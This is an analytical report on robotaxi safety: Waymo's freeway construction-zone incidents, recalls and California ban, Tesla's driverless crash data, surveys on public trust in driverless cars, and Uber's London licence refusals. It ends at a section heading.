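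Only one of Tesla's 24 crashes seems to have injured anyone. One injury crash in 2 million miles is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 2.8 per million miles. Tesla could therefore be safer than Waymo or no safer than the human drivers in Waymo's first study.

Motorhead stresses that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much further. Tesla had counted 380,000 driverless miles by late July, which implies about 24 crashes per million miles up to then, compared with about nine per million in August and September. If both sets of figures are right, the crash rate fell even though the number of crashes rose. The numbers are small, and Tesla released its crash narratives only in May 2026, so few outsiders have had time to separate the serious crashes from the trivial ones.

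Motorhead found that five of Tesla's 43 crash reports describe a remote employee driving the vehicle at the time of the crash. It found no such description in the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. Although this doesn't establish which cars drive better, it suggests that Tesla has accepted a kind of risk that its two rivals have designed their services to avoid.

Chinese operators disclose less information that outsiders can check. Baidu said in November 2025 that Apollo Go averaged one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres (about 6.3 million miles), which would be an excellent rate. But China has no public crash-by-crash database like NHTSA's, so outsiders cannot confirm the count or compare it with that of human drivers on the same roads. Pony.ai and WeRide report their fleets, rides and revenue to investors, but those figures are of little use for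 calculating a crash rate. Some failures become public because people film them. In August 2025, an Apollo Go car with a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing.

### From the first freeway entries to the ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing. A passenger could now travel 45 miles from central San Francisco to San Jose's airport, Police1 reported.

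On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Waymo supplied this chronology for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

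On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a San Francisco passenger, described a similar ride in ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026). His car went through the cones and sped up, and a highway patrol officer gave chase. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* that one rider who had expected to die received three free rides.

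The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The more senior Safety Board asked for more data on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Sataua dates the return of freeway rides to late July, so Waymo probably drove on freeways for some weeks before it let the public ride there again.

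Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the later recall filing 26E-086, reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

A Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol officers running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

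California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar driverless cars from freeways, but the public learned of this only on 17 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working, even after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May entries. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but still tests on freeways with safety drivers. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for the closed-lane problem and one for a fault in how the cars respond to police hand signals.

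Accounts differ on the date of the last entries, which affects how bad those entries look. The DMV told reporters that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The recall filing dates three entries to 9 November. KQED wrote on 17 November that the Burlingame entries had happened "last week", which fits the later date. Either there were two groups of three cars or someone gave the wrong day. The filing is the better source for the sequence, since Waymo has the vehicle logs and no obvious reason to say the entries came after its own fix if they came before it.

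### Five recalls in a year

Two of the five recalls Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 involved the closed lanes. Popa counted the June recall as the company's sixth, so the total is now at least eight.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | New software, already installed |
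| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive; no final fix at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | New software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway rides; final fix in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software, installed by 6 November |

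The vehicle counts differ mostly because the fleet was growing. Each recall covered the cars Waymo had at the time that could have the fault, and the counts rose by 46 per cent in a year. June's recall covered only fifth-generation cars able to use freeways, while May's also covered sixth-generation cars, but June's total is higher because it includes cars from another month of production. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls, but that is June's figure, probably copied by mistake.

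The school-bus fault began with a software release in August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what others would do, and the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. On 30 October it decided to install a fix outside its normal schedule. The cars received 12 traffic citations and hit nobody.

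The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, Claims Journal reports.

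Waymo handled the floodwater case better, acting after a single incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. That same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

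### Growth, money and more assertive driving

Waymo has grown fast. It served five cities in November 2025 (CBS News) and 15 metropolitan areas a year later (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 14 August 2026, seven weeks after the return to freeways, the CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan. Waymo had requested the approval in *Advice Letter 0004*, in connection with a larger California territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

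Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, said the company aimed to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it was providing a little over half that. In February 2026, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, up from about $45 billion in late 2024.

That money could improve safety or harm it. Waymo is in no danger of running out of cash, so it doesn't face the funder's deadline in Koopman's story. A scandal that cut its value by a tenth would also cost its owners more than $12 billion. But investors who value a company with modest revenue at $126 billion expect it to grow. Freeways matter to that growth because they make airport trips and longer journeys practical.

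Waymo has also made its cars less hesitant. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that they had begun to drive more like local taxi drivers. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, told the paper that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive", partly so that the service could grow in busy San Francisco. There are good safety reasons for this, since a car that hesitates can confuse other drivers and one that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance.

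Two of the recalls involve a related trade-off: the cars gave too much weight to getting out of the way when they passed school buses, and to avoiding other hazards in some of the May freeway entries. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian after its software made it pull over. In all three cases, engineers had programmed the car to keep moving for a sensible reason, but it did so in the wrong situation. No published evidence connects Waymo's faults to its push for assertive driving, and the feature for yielding to buses existed before the August release that caused the problem.

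### Normal safety work or premature expansion

Waymo describes its recalls as routine safety work. It called the November filings "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and Quartz (2026) quotes its June statement that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and told regulators on its own initiative. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands.

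Much of the record suggests that Waymo has a working safety management system, at least compared with Uber and Cruise. Waymo has committees with the authority to restrict the service, and in April and May they used it within about a day. The company found the first school-bus event without receiving a complaint. Uber had no safety department when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and Cruise's leaders kept their fleet running after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

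However, the recalls were voluntary only in a limited sense. A company that knows of a safety defect must file a recall, so it mostly chooses when to recognise the defect. NHTSA was already investigating the school-bus violations when Waymo decided on that recall. Waymo also wrote the recall chronologies, which list its decisions but not the arguments behind them. Nobody has published internal Waymo messages like those that revealed so much in the Uber and Cruise cases.

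The case that Waymo expanded too soon rests on its cars repeatedly entering freeway roadworks. After they did so in April, Waymo made changes. After they did so again in May, it issued a recall and returned to the freeway 38 days after those entries. More entries followed in October and November. Each time, Waymo had wrongly judged that its fix was good enough for driverless cars at freeway speed. Finding closed lanes is also an ordinary part of freeway driving, since roadworks are common and contractors mark them with signs, lights and cones.

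The events of October are the most troubling. In the spring, Waymo had restricted freeway driving almost immediately. In the autumn, its cars entered closed lanes eight times over five weeks, and there was no general pause until California intervened. This may have an innocent explanation, since the entries were spread out, the cars may have been passing far more roadworks correctly, and Waymo may have restricted particular roads without announcing it. But the pattern also fits what Diane Vaughan described at NASA, where people came to see a fault as normal because it had not yet hurt anyone.

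Waymo could not have detected this danger from its crash statistics, because the 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. Even if each entry had carried a 1 per cent chance of killing a road worker, there would have been a 79 per cent chance of no deaths across all 24.

A company's overall crash rate can also hide a much higher rate in a new kind of driving. Suppose a company has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles over 260 million miles of city streets, then drives 10 million miles on freeways at a rate six times as high. Its overall rate would go from 82 per cent below a human rate of 2.8 to 79 per cent below it, and most people would read those two figures as the same result. Waymo's two journal studies covered city streets, so they could not have shown whether its cars were ready for freeways.

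A low average crash rate therefore cannot prove that a company has a good safety culture. The average reflects decisions made long ago, so good sensors, cautious settings and years of engineering can keep crashes rare even after managers have begun to take more chances. Culture affects how a company responds to the next warning. A careful company and a careless one could have the same crash rate this year if they started with the same software.

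One failure does not prove a bad culture. When seven cars drive through cones on the same night, the cause is probably a single software fault rather than seven separate lapses of judgement. Waymo also provides enough rides that even rare faults will appear. At half a million rides a week, the 11 autumn entries come to about one for every 260,000 rides, though most of those rides were not on or near freeways. A company that looks hard for faults and files recalls for them will also have a longer list of known faults and recalls than one that does neither.

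How a company responds to a known fault is better evidence than its average crash rate or its list of recalls. Waymo responded quickly and cautiously to the flood. It also responded quickly to the school-bus violations, but its response was apparently incomplete. On freeways, it acted quickly in the spring, when the problem was new, but more slowly in the autumn, when it had already stopped twice for the same hazard.

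## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Few passengers read recall filings, so their trust in an operator may have little to do with how it handles faults. Surveys measure how much people trust driverless cars, and experiments test what raises or lowers that trust. Most of these studies record what people say they would do, which can differ from what they actually do.

### How many people would ride

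Recent national surveys consistently show that most Americans are reluctant to ride in a driverless car. The two largest date from early 2026. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) covers 8,567 adults, and *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) covers 5,119 members of Pew Research Center's national panel. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) covers only vehicle owners. YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) are smaller online polls. Kelley Blue Book reported the results of a January 2025 survey by AAA, a US motoring organisation.

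| Survey | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, in Kelley Blue Book | January 2025 | 888 adults | 13% would trust a self-driving car; 53% would not choose a robotaxi |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,002 adults | 22% would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount; 74% little or not at all |
| Bishop | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable riding; 71% would not |
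| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | 25% would be comfortable riding alone |
| JD Power | April 2026 | 2,898 vehicle owners | Fewer than 25% are comfortable riding |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 citizens | 32% would want to ride; 55% would not; 4% already had |

Trust also depends on the purpose of the trip. JD Power found that 54 per cent of vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31 per cent to carry children. London may soon have robotaxis, but in GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a June survey for the city's government, 29 per cent of Londoners supported driverless passenger cars in the city and 42 per cent opposed them.

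It is unclear whether American opinion is improving. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26 per cent of people were enthusiastic about driverless cars in March 2025. The share had risen to 32 per cent by May 2026, a change barely larger than the polls' combined margin of error. JD Power's confidence index was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over those years. But its question was about a car that could drive itself anywhere, which no operator offers, and its results covered only licensed drivers who already knew something about automation.

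### People who have ridden, and what they do

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more positive about the cars than people who have not. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 per cent of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of non-riders. Bishop used a stricter measure, "extremely or very comfortable", and found 40 per cent among riders and 5 per cent among non-riders.

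Much of this gap may have existed before the ride. If a quarter of adults were comfortable with the idea and only they tried it, every rider would report being comfortable, even if the ride had changed nobody's mind. Riders also differ from other people in ways that predict comfort. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18 per cent of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3 per cent of those with some college education, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so.

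Some people who say they have ridden in a driverless car may also be mistaken. The question in Pew Research Center (2026) defined a driverless car as one that "drives itself without a driver". If 5 per cent of adults had been in one, that would be about 13 million people. Waymo provides roughly 26 million rides a year at its November 2026 pace, and it was smaller in February, so they could have averaged only about two rides each a year. Regular customers take many more than that. Some respondents probably counted a Tesla with driver assistance or ticked the wrong box. Such errors can badly distort a survey of something rare.

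Some evidence suggests that riding builds trust. JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* (2024) reports confidence of 76 per cent among robotaxi riders, 34 per cent among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 per cent among the general population, although people in those cities may have been keener on technology to begin with. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one user described gradually feeling more at ease after many rides without the problems they had expected. A spokesman for AAA Oregon/Idaho said his own trip "honestly started to feel like any other time I've been a passenger".

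These descriptions concern comfort, which is little evidence of safety, and riders seem partly aware of this. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and the same share wanted the option of taking manual control of a driverless car. People who had ridden in one were just as likely as others to want both.

Opinion polls are a poor guide to robotaxi sales. In August 2025, YouGov asked people which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, and 78 per cent chose the one with a human driver. When JD Power's 2024 study put a similar choice to robotaxi riders, 77 per cent chose the robotaxi. An operator can grow for years by serving only the 32 per cent of US adults who are willing to ride, about 85 million people. The unwilling majority matters more as voters and road users than as customers. In a May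 2026 poll, 31 per cent of respondents supported allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 51 per cent opposed it.

### After a crash or a scandal

The largest change in opinion that pollsters have recorded around a crash came in spring 2018, after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that 73 per cent of US drivers told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 per cent in late 2017. AAA questioned 1,014 people, and two polls of that size would rarely differ by more than about four points by chance alone. Among millennials, the figure rose from 49 to 64 per cent, according to Fortune (2018).

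A Tesla driver using Autopilot also died in California that spring, so Uber's crash in Tempe cannot account for the whole ten-point increase. The increase did not last. AAA's figure had fallen to 55 per cent by 2022, lower than before the crash, and then rose to 68 per cent in early 2023, as Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reported. That 13-point rise was larger than the increase after Tempe, and it has no single obvious cause.

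A 2019 survey in Pittsburgh, where Uber was also testing, asked people whether Herzberg's death had changed their view of sharing the road with self-driving cars. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed 726 complete responses. About 36 per cent of respondents said their opinion had become more negative, 61 per cent reported no change, and 3 per cent had become more positive. Among those whose opinion had become more negative, 36 per cent still felt safe around the cars, compared with 77 per cent of those who reported no change. A local cycling and walking charity ran the survey, and about half the respondents were its members. People also remember their past opinions poorly, and someone who had always disliked the cars may attribute that dislike to the crash.

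National polls show no loss of trust in self-driving cars after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company lost its permits. AAA's survey of early 2023, before the accident, found that 68 per cent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars. The share was 66 per cent in the next yearly survey, after the accident, and 61 per cent in January 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). JD Power's index rose slightly, from 37 in 2023 to 39 in 2024. Neither survey asked about Cruise by name, and a national sample contains very few people from San Francisco. Cruise could therefore have lost most of its own customers' trust without affecting these figures. Its cars had stopped running, so nobody could observe whether passengers would have come back.

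Surveys of a single brand show sharper changes. YouGov tracks whether people have recently heard good or bad things about companies. Tesla's score fell from 9.8 to −2.6 in eight days one April, after reports of a crash involving Autopilot. The score reflects the news people had noticed more than their trust in the company. An earlier Tesla crash, which became public in June 2016, had a much smaller effect on attitudes to the technology. Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016) reports that interest in self-driving fell by about three points, while awareness of it rose by about ten.

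### Whether one system's failure lowers trust in others

Widen and Koopman warned that one reckless company could damage trust in the whole industry. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence on that kind of spillover. Its 13 studies, with 3,724 people, were all about government services rather than cars.

In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman whose weekly hours of home care had dropped from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make wrong calculations in a different state. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers found similar-sized gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology.

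People seem to generalise more from algorithms than from humans because they think algorithms are much alike. Longoni and colleagues asked how similar algorithms doing such work were to one another, and how similar people doing it were. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in expected failures. In another study, they told some participants that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them. This lowered expected failure from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person.

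Nobody gave a rating before reading about the failure, so some participants may have expected algorithms to be worse from the start. The researchers partly addressed this weakness by giving everyone the same typical error rate, 35 to 40 per cent. A general dislike of algorithms should also have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ, but it mostly didn't.

Generalising from one robotaxi to others is sensible within a fleet, where the cars may share software. It is doubtful across companies, since Waymo and Tesla, for example, write their software separately. An operator with a good record could therefore benefit from explaining how its system differs from a rival's, if the difference is real.

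Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, expected failure was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone. This offers some support for Bryan Reimer's advice that operators should be open about their remote staff. But those staff mostly advise the car and seldom make the decision that prevents a crash, so presenting them as overseers could win an operator unwarranted trust.

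Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with brands. After a scandal over wrong benefit payments, participants rated the chance of the same failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants mostly attributed the brand's failure to people. If this carries over to cars, distrust should spread further after a crash that people blame on self-driving software than after one they blame on misconduct by managers. The polls after Tempe and Cruise fit that pattern, but they are weak support because the two cases differ in so many other ways.

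Trust may also depend on the type of mistake. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces an abstract describing experiments in which people read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. Most drivers would find it easy to avoid a lane closed off with cones. Driving into one is dangerous in itself, but when a Waymo car does it, people may also conclude that the car drives badly in general, although Waymo's injury record is very good.

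Trust can recover quickly when people watch a machine succeed. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed participants videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, they bet money either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss. Successful attempts restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, without any apology or explanation. The bets make this better evidence than a questionnaire, but dropping an object is much less serious than injuring a pedestrian, so the finding may not apply to self-driving car accidents.

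### Why people ask more of a machine

People want a self-driving car to be much safer than a human driver before they will ride in it. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans for the lowest level of safety they would accept in a ride from Uber or Lyft, with half the questions about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11 per cent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's modelling supported putting the cars on sale.

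One possible reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This does not prove overconfidence, because a few drunk or reckless drivers cause many crashes and most people can be safer than the mean. In a second study, 896 people therefore ranked themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers, which cannot be true of half the population. In both studies, people who rated themselves highly wanted the self-driving car to be safer.

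A third study, with 1,925 people, suggests that overconfidence is not the main reason people want self-driving cars to be safer than most drivers. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 per cent. The researchers told half of them that most people overestimate their own abilities. Those participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and accepted less safety from human drivers, but they still wanted about as much from self-driving cars.

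Shariff and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. A demand for extra safety can also be reasonable, because a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, and one driver's bad habits don't spread to thousands of other cars as a software fault can.

Promises of safety may worsen the reaction to a crash. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People dislike being harmed by something meant to protect them. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers could face the same anger after a death, though the cited studies did not test this with robotaxis.

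Blame follows a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and trusted it less, in five of six crash scenarios, although the events were identical for both. The sixth scenario produced the opposite result, which a follow-up traced to how capable people thought the car was.

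Other experiments suggest the opposite. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people found harm to pedestrians more acceptable when an automated vehicle, rather than a driver, caused it, and thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm. The results may differ because some studies measured attitudes to the machine, some to the morality of the outcome and some to the company.

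### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Most of this research concerns ability, the first of the three grounds for trust that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described. Crash news, safety thresholds and a smooth ride all influence whether people think the car can drive. An operator's crash record also bears on ability. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha found that pedestrians and cyclists felt safer around self-driving cars if they thought the manufacturers were competent at managing the cars. Causation could run in either direction, since people who feel safe may conclude that the manufacturer is competent.

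The way a company behaves after a crash bears more on integrity than on ability. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, Hurst and Sintov (2022) tested the effects of the two separately. In their main experiment, 938 people each read one of eight messages describing either a manufacturer or its vehicle technology, with high or low competence and high or low integrity. "Integrity" included good intentions and shared values, so it also covered what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence. Messages that raised the perceived integrity of the technology made people more willing to use the cars and to support policies that favoured them.

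People can apparently think of a car as honest, for example if it warns passengers openly about dangers. An operator could therefore use its cars' screens and voice messages to seem trustworthy while withholding crash reports from the public. The experiment used invented descriptions and measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it doesn't establish how people would react to a real company with a long and mixed record.

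Tesla's record is a real example of damage to perceived integrity. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 US consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report (EVIR), a market research group. 81 per cent of respondents agreed with a ruling that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" could mislead people. The question mentioned an official finding, which probably led some of them to agree.

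Research on driverless cars has focused less on apologies. In *Why scapegoating can ruin an apology*, 392 South Koreans imagined that they had bought a car from a fictional company whose faulty seat belts then caused severe casualties in a crash. The main conclusion was that a company can ruin its apology by scapegoating. Cruise's early statements drew attention to the driver of the Nissan. They were accurate but incomplete, and a company that points to someone else's fault while omitting its own takes a similar risk.

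None of these experiments varied an operator's profit motive, its executives' bonuses or its launch deadlines, the pressures most likely to make people doubt its benevolence. An inexpensive experiment could do so by describing the same crash twice, once at a company that had postponed a launch to fix a fault and once at a company that had refused to.

People also base their trust on things other than the vehicle itself. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that companies can use an established brand's reputation to encourage people to adopt driverless cars, although a record of making reliable mechanical parts is little evidence of good driving software. In a small study, *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, 13 of 24 people who had first tried a self-driving car said their trust carried over to an automated vehicle for pavements. Two of them assumed that the same developers had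 made both. The robotaxi users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* based some of their trust on government oversight and on gradual testing with safety operators. Trusting a service because of government oversight is sensible only if the regulator examines the company closely.

### Whether trust follows a company's safety

When YouGov asked in May 2026 whether it was safer to ride in a car driven by an average person or in a driverless car, 65 per cent chose the human driver and 7 per cent chose the driverless car, although Waymo's cars have a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. The question named no company, and doubt about an unknown operator is reasonable. But Waymo provides most US robotaxi rides, so people who knew its record should have been less sure of the human driver.

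Support for robotaxis is higher where Waymo operates. An EVIR survey of more than 3,000 people found that 52 per cent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 per cent elsewhere, according to Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. InsideEVs reports that 56 per cent of women in those areas worried more about the safety of driverless cars than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69 per cent of women elsewhere. People in these areas may have noticed that the cars drive well, or they may just be used to them. Waymo may also have chosen to launch in places that were already friendly to robotaxis.

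Answers are much more negative when pollsters name Tesla. In an EVIR survey reported in Molla's *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (2025), about half of Americans thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving technology should be illegal, and about a third said it made them less likely to buy a Tesla. In EVIR's March 2026 poll, 87 per cent had concerns about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, 69 per cent would not consider using them, and 72 per cent said the service made them trust the company less. Only 5 per cent of the same respondents said they were ready to use robotaxis at all. Without the same questions about Waymo, these figures cannot show how much of the distrust is specific to Tesla.

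Tesla's reputation worsened sharply between 2018 and 2025. In 2018, weeks after the fatal Autopilot crash in California, a survey by the car-shopping site Autolist found that consumers trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop self-driving cars (CleanTechnica, *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?*, 2018). By 2025, Tesla and the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast were the only car brands in EVIR's data that more people distrusted than trusted, and most people had no opinion of VinFast (*Tesla skepticism continues to grow, robotaxi demo fails to impress Austin*). Tesla had only just begun carrying robotaxi passengers, so its driverless crash record cannot explain the change. Its customers' crashes, its missed deadlines and its marketing could explain some of it.

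Political feeling about Elon Musk, who worked in the Trump administration in early 2025, is another likely cause. Driverless cars in general hardly divide the parties. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 33 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 34 per cent of Trump voters were enthusiastic about them. A large partisan gap over Tesla's robotaxis would therefore suggest that voters were reacting to Musk or the company rather than the technology. To measure that gap, a pollster would need to ask voters of both parties the same questions about Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and show half of the respondents each company's crash record first.

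## Licensing decisions and audits that examine the company

A licensing authority can demand an operator's records, question its managers and refuse it permission to carry passengers. Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis and minicabs, refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019. Uber's London cars had human drivers, but few cases show in as much detail how a regulator judges whether a ride company deserves trust. The dispute was largely about faulty software and incomplete reports to officials, and a robotaxi operator could have both problems.

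### The "fit and proper" test in London

Any company that takes minicab bookings in London needs an operator's licence from Transport for London (TfL). Drivers and cars need separate licences. Under a 1998 Act, TfL must grant the operator's licence if it is satisfied that the applicant, which can be a company, is a "fit and proper person" and meets other requirements. TfL can attach conditions to the licence and choose any term up to five years.

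Westminster Magistrates' Court set out the test for fitness to hold a licence in *Reasons* (2020), its decision on Uber's second appeal. An applicant must have the qualities and qualifications that the work reasonably requires, but need not be perfect. Past misconduct counts even if new managers have taken over, though the question is whether the company is fit now. A company can appeal against a refusal, and the court decides afresh on the evidence available at the hearing. The company can keep operating in the meantime, so Uber's cars stayed on the road after both refusals.

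| Date | Decision on Uber's London licence | Term |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | TfL granted it | 5 years |
| May 2017 | TfL granted it | 4 months |
| September 2017 | TfL refused it | – |
| June 2018 | Court granted it on appeal | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL granted it | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refused it | – |
| September 2020 | Court granted it on appeal | 18 months |
| March 2022 | TfL granted it | 30 months |
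| September 2024 | TfL granted it | 30 months |

The Independent reported Uber's 2022 London licence. Uber's current licence there runs until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024).

### Greyball and the first refusal

TfL's concerns in 2017 were mostly about Uber's candour. In 2014 it had asked Uber who accepted each booking, because only a licensed operator could legally do so. Uber replied that its London company accepted the booking and then passed it to a driver. In two later court cases, in Britain and Canada, Uber companies said the driver accepted first. TfL decided that the 2014 account was "full, but false in a material respect", according to its written case for the first appeal, the *Skeleton Argument of Transport for London*. Uber's witness conceded that some of the information had been wrong or insufficient,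 but he had found no sign that anyone meant to mislead TfL.

The second concern was Greyball, software that let Uber show selected users an altered version of its app. Press reports in March 2017 said that Uber had used it in some places outside London to avoid enforcement officers investigating the service. Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018) notes that directors of Uber's London company were responsible for some of those places. One senior manager had taken part in emails about Greyball, and Uber's witness accepted that a reader could reasonably take them as approval. TfL had to press Uber repeatedly for most of this information.

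While the appeal was pending, TfL also learned that hackers had taken data from more than 2.5 million of the London company's accounts in 2016, and that Uber had paid them $100,000. The London company did not find out for over a year. A regulator that licenses a local subsidiary may therefore learn little about the rest of the group's conduct, even if the subsidiary's managers are honest.

By the June 2018 hearing, Uber had accepted that the refusal was justified. It had appointed outside directors to its London board and set up a committee to oversee compliance. ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London* reported that it had also limited drivers' hours and introduced a 24-hour telephone line. TfL took a neutral position. The chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, found that Uber had been unfit in September 2017 and for some months afterwards, but had since become fit.

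The magistrate granted Uber a short licence so that TfL could see whether the company's changes worked. One condition required an independent check of Uber's systems and policies, with a verified report every six months (Rosehill, 2018, *Why Uber Got A 15 Month Licence To Run In London*). A taxi drivers' group argued in the High Court that she had unlawfully put an unproven company on probation. Burnett and Supperstone (2019), in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court*, rejected this argument. They agreed that the court could not license a company in the hope that it would become fit, but found that the magistrate had not done so.

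### Impostor drivers and the second refusal

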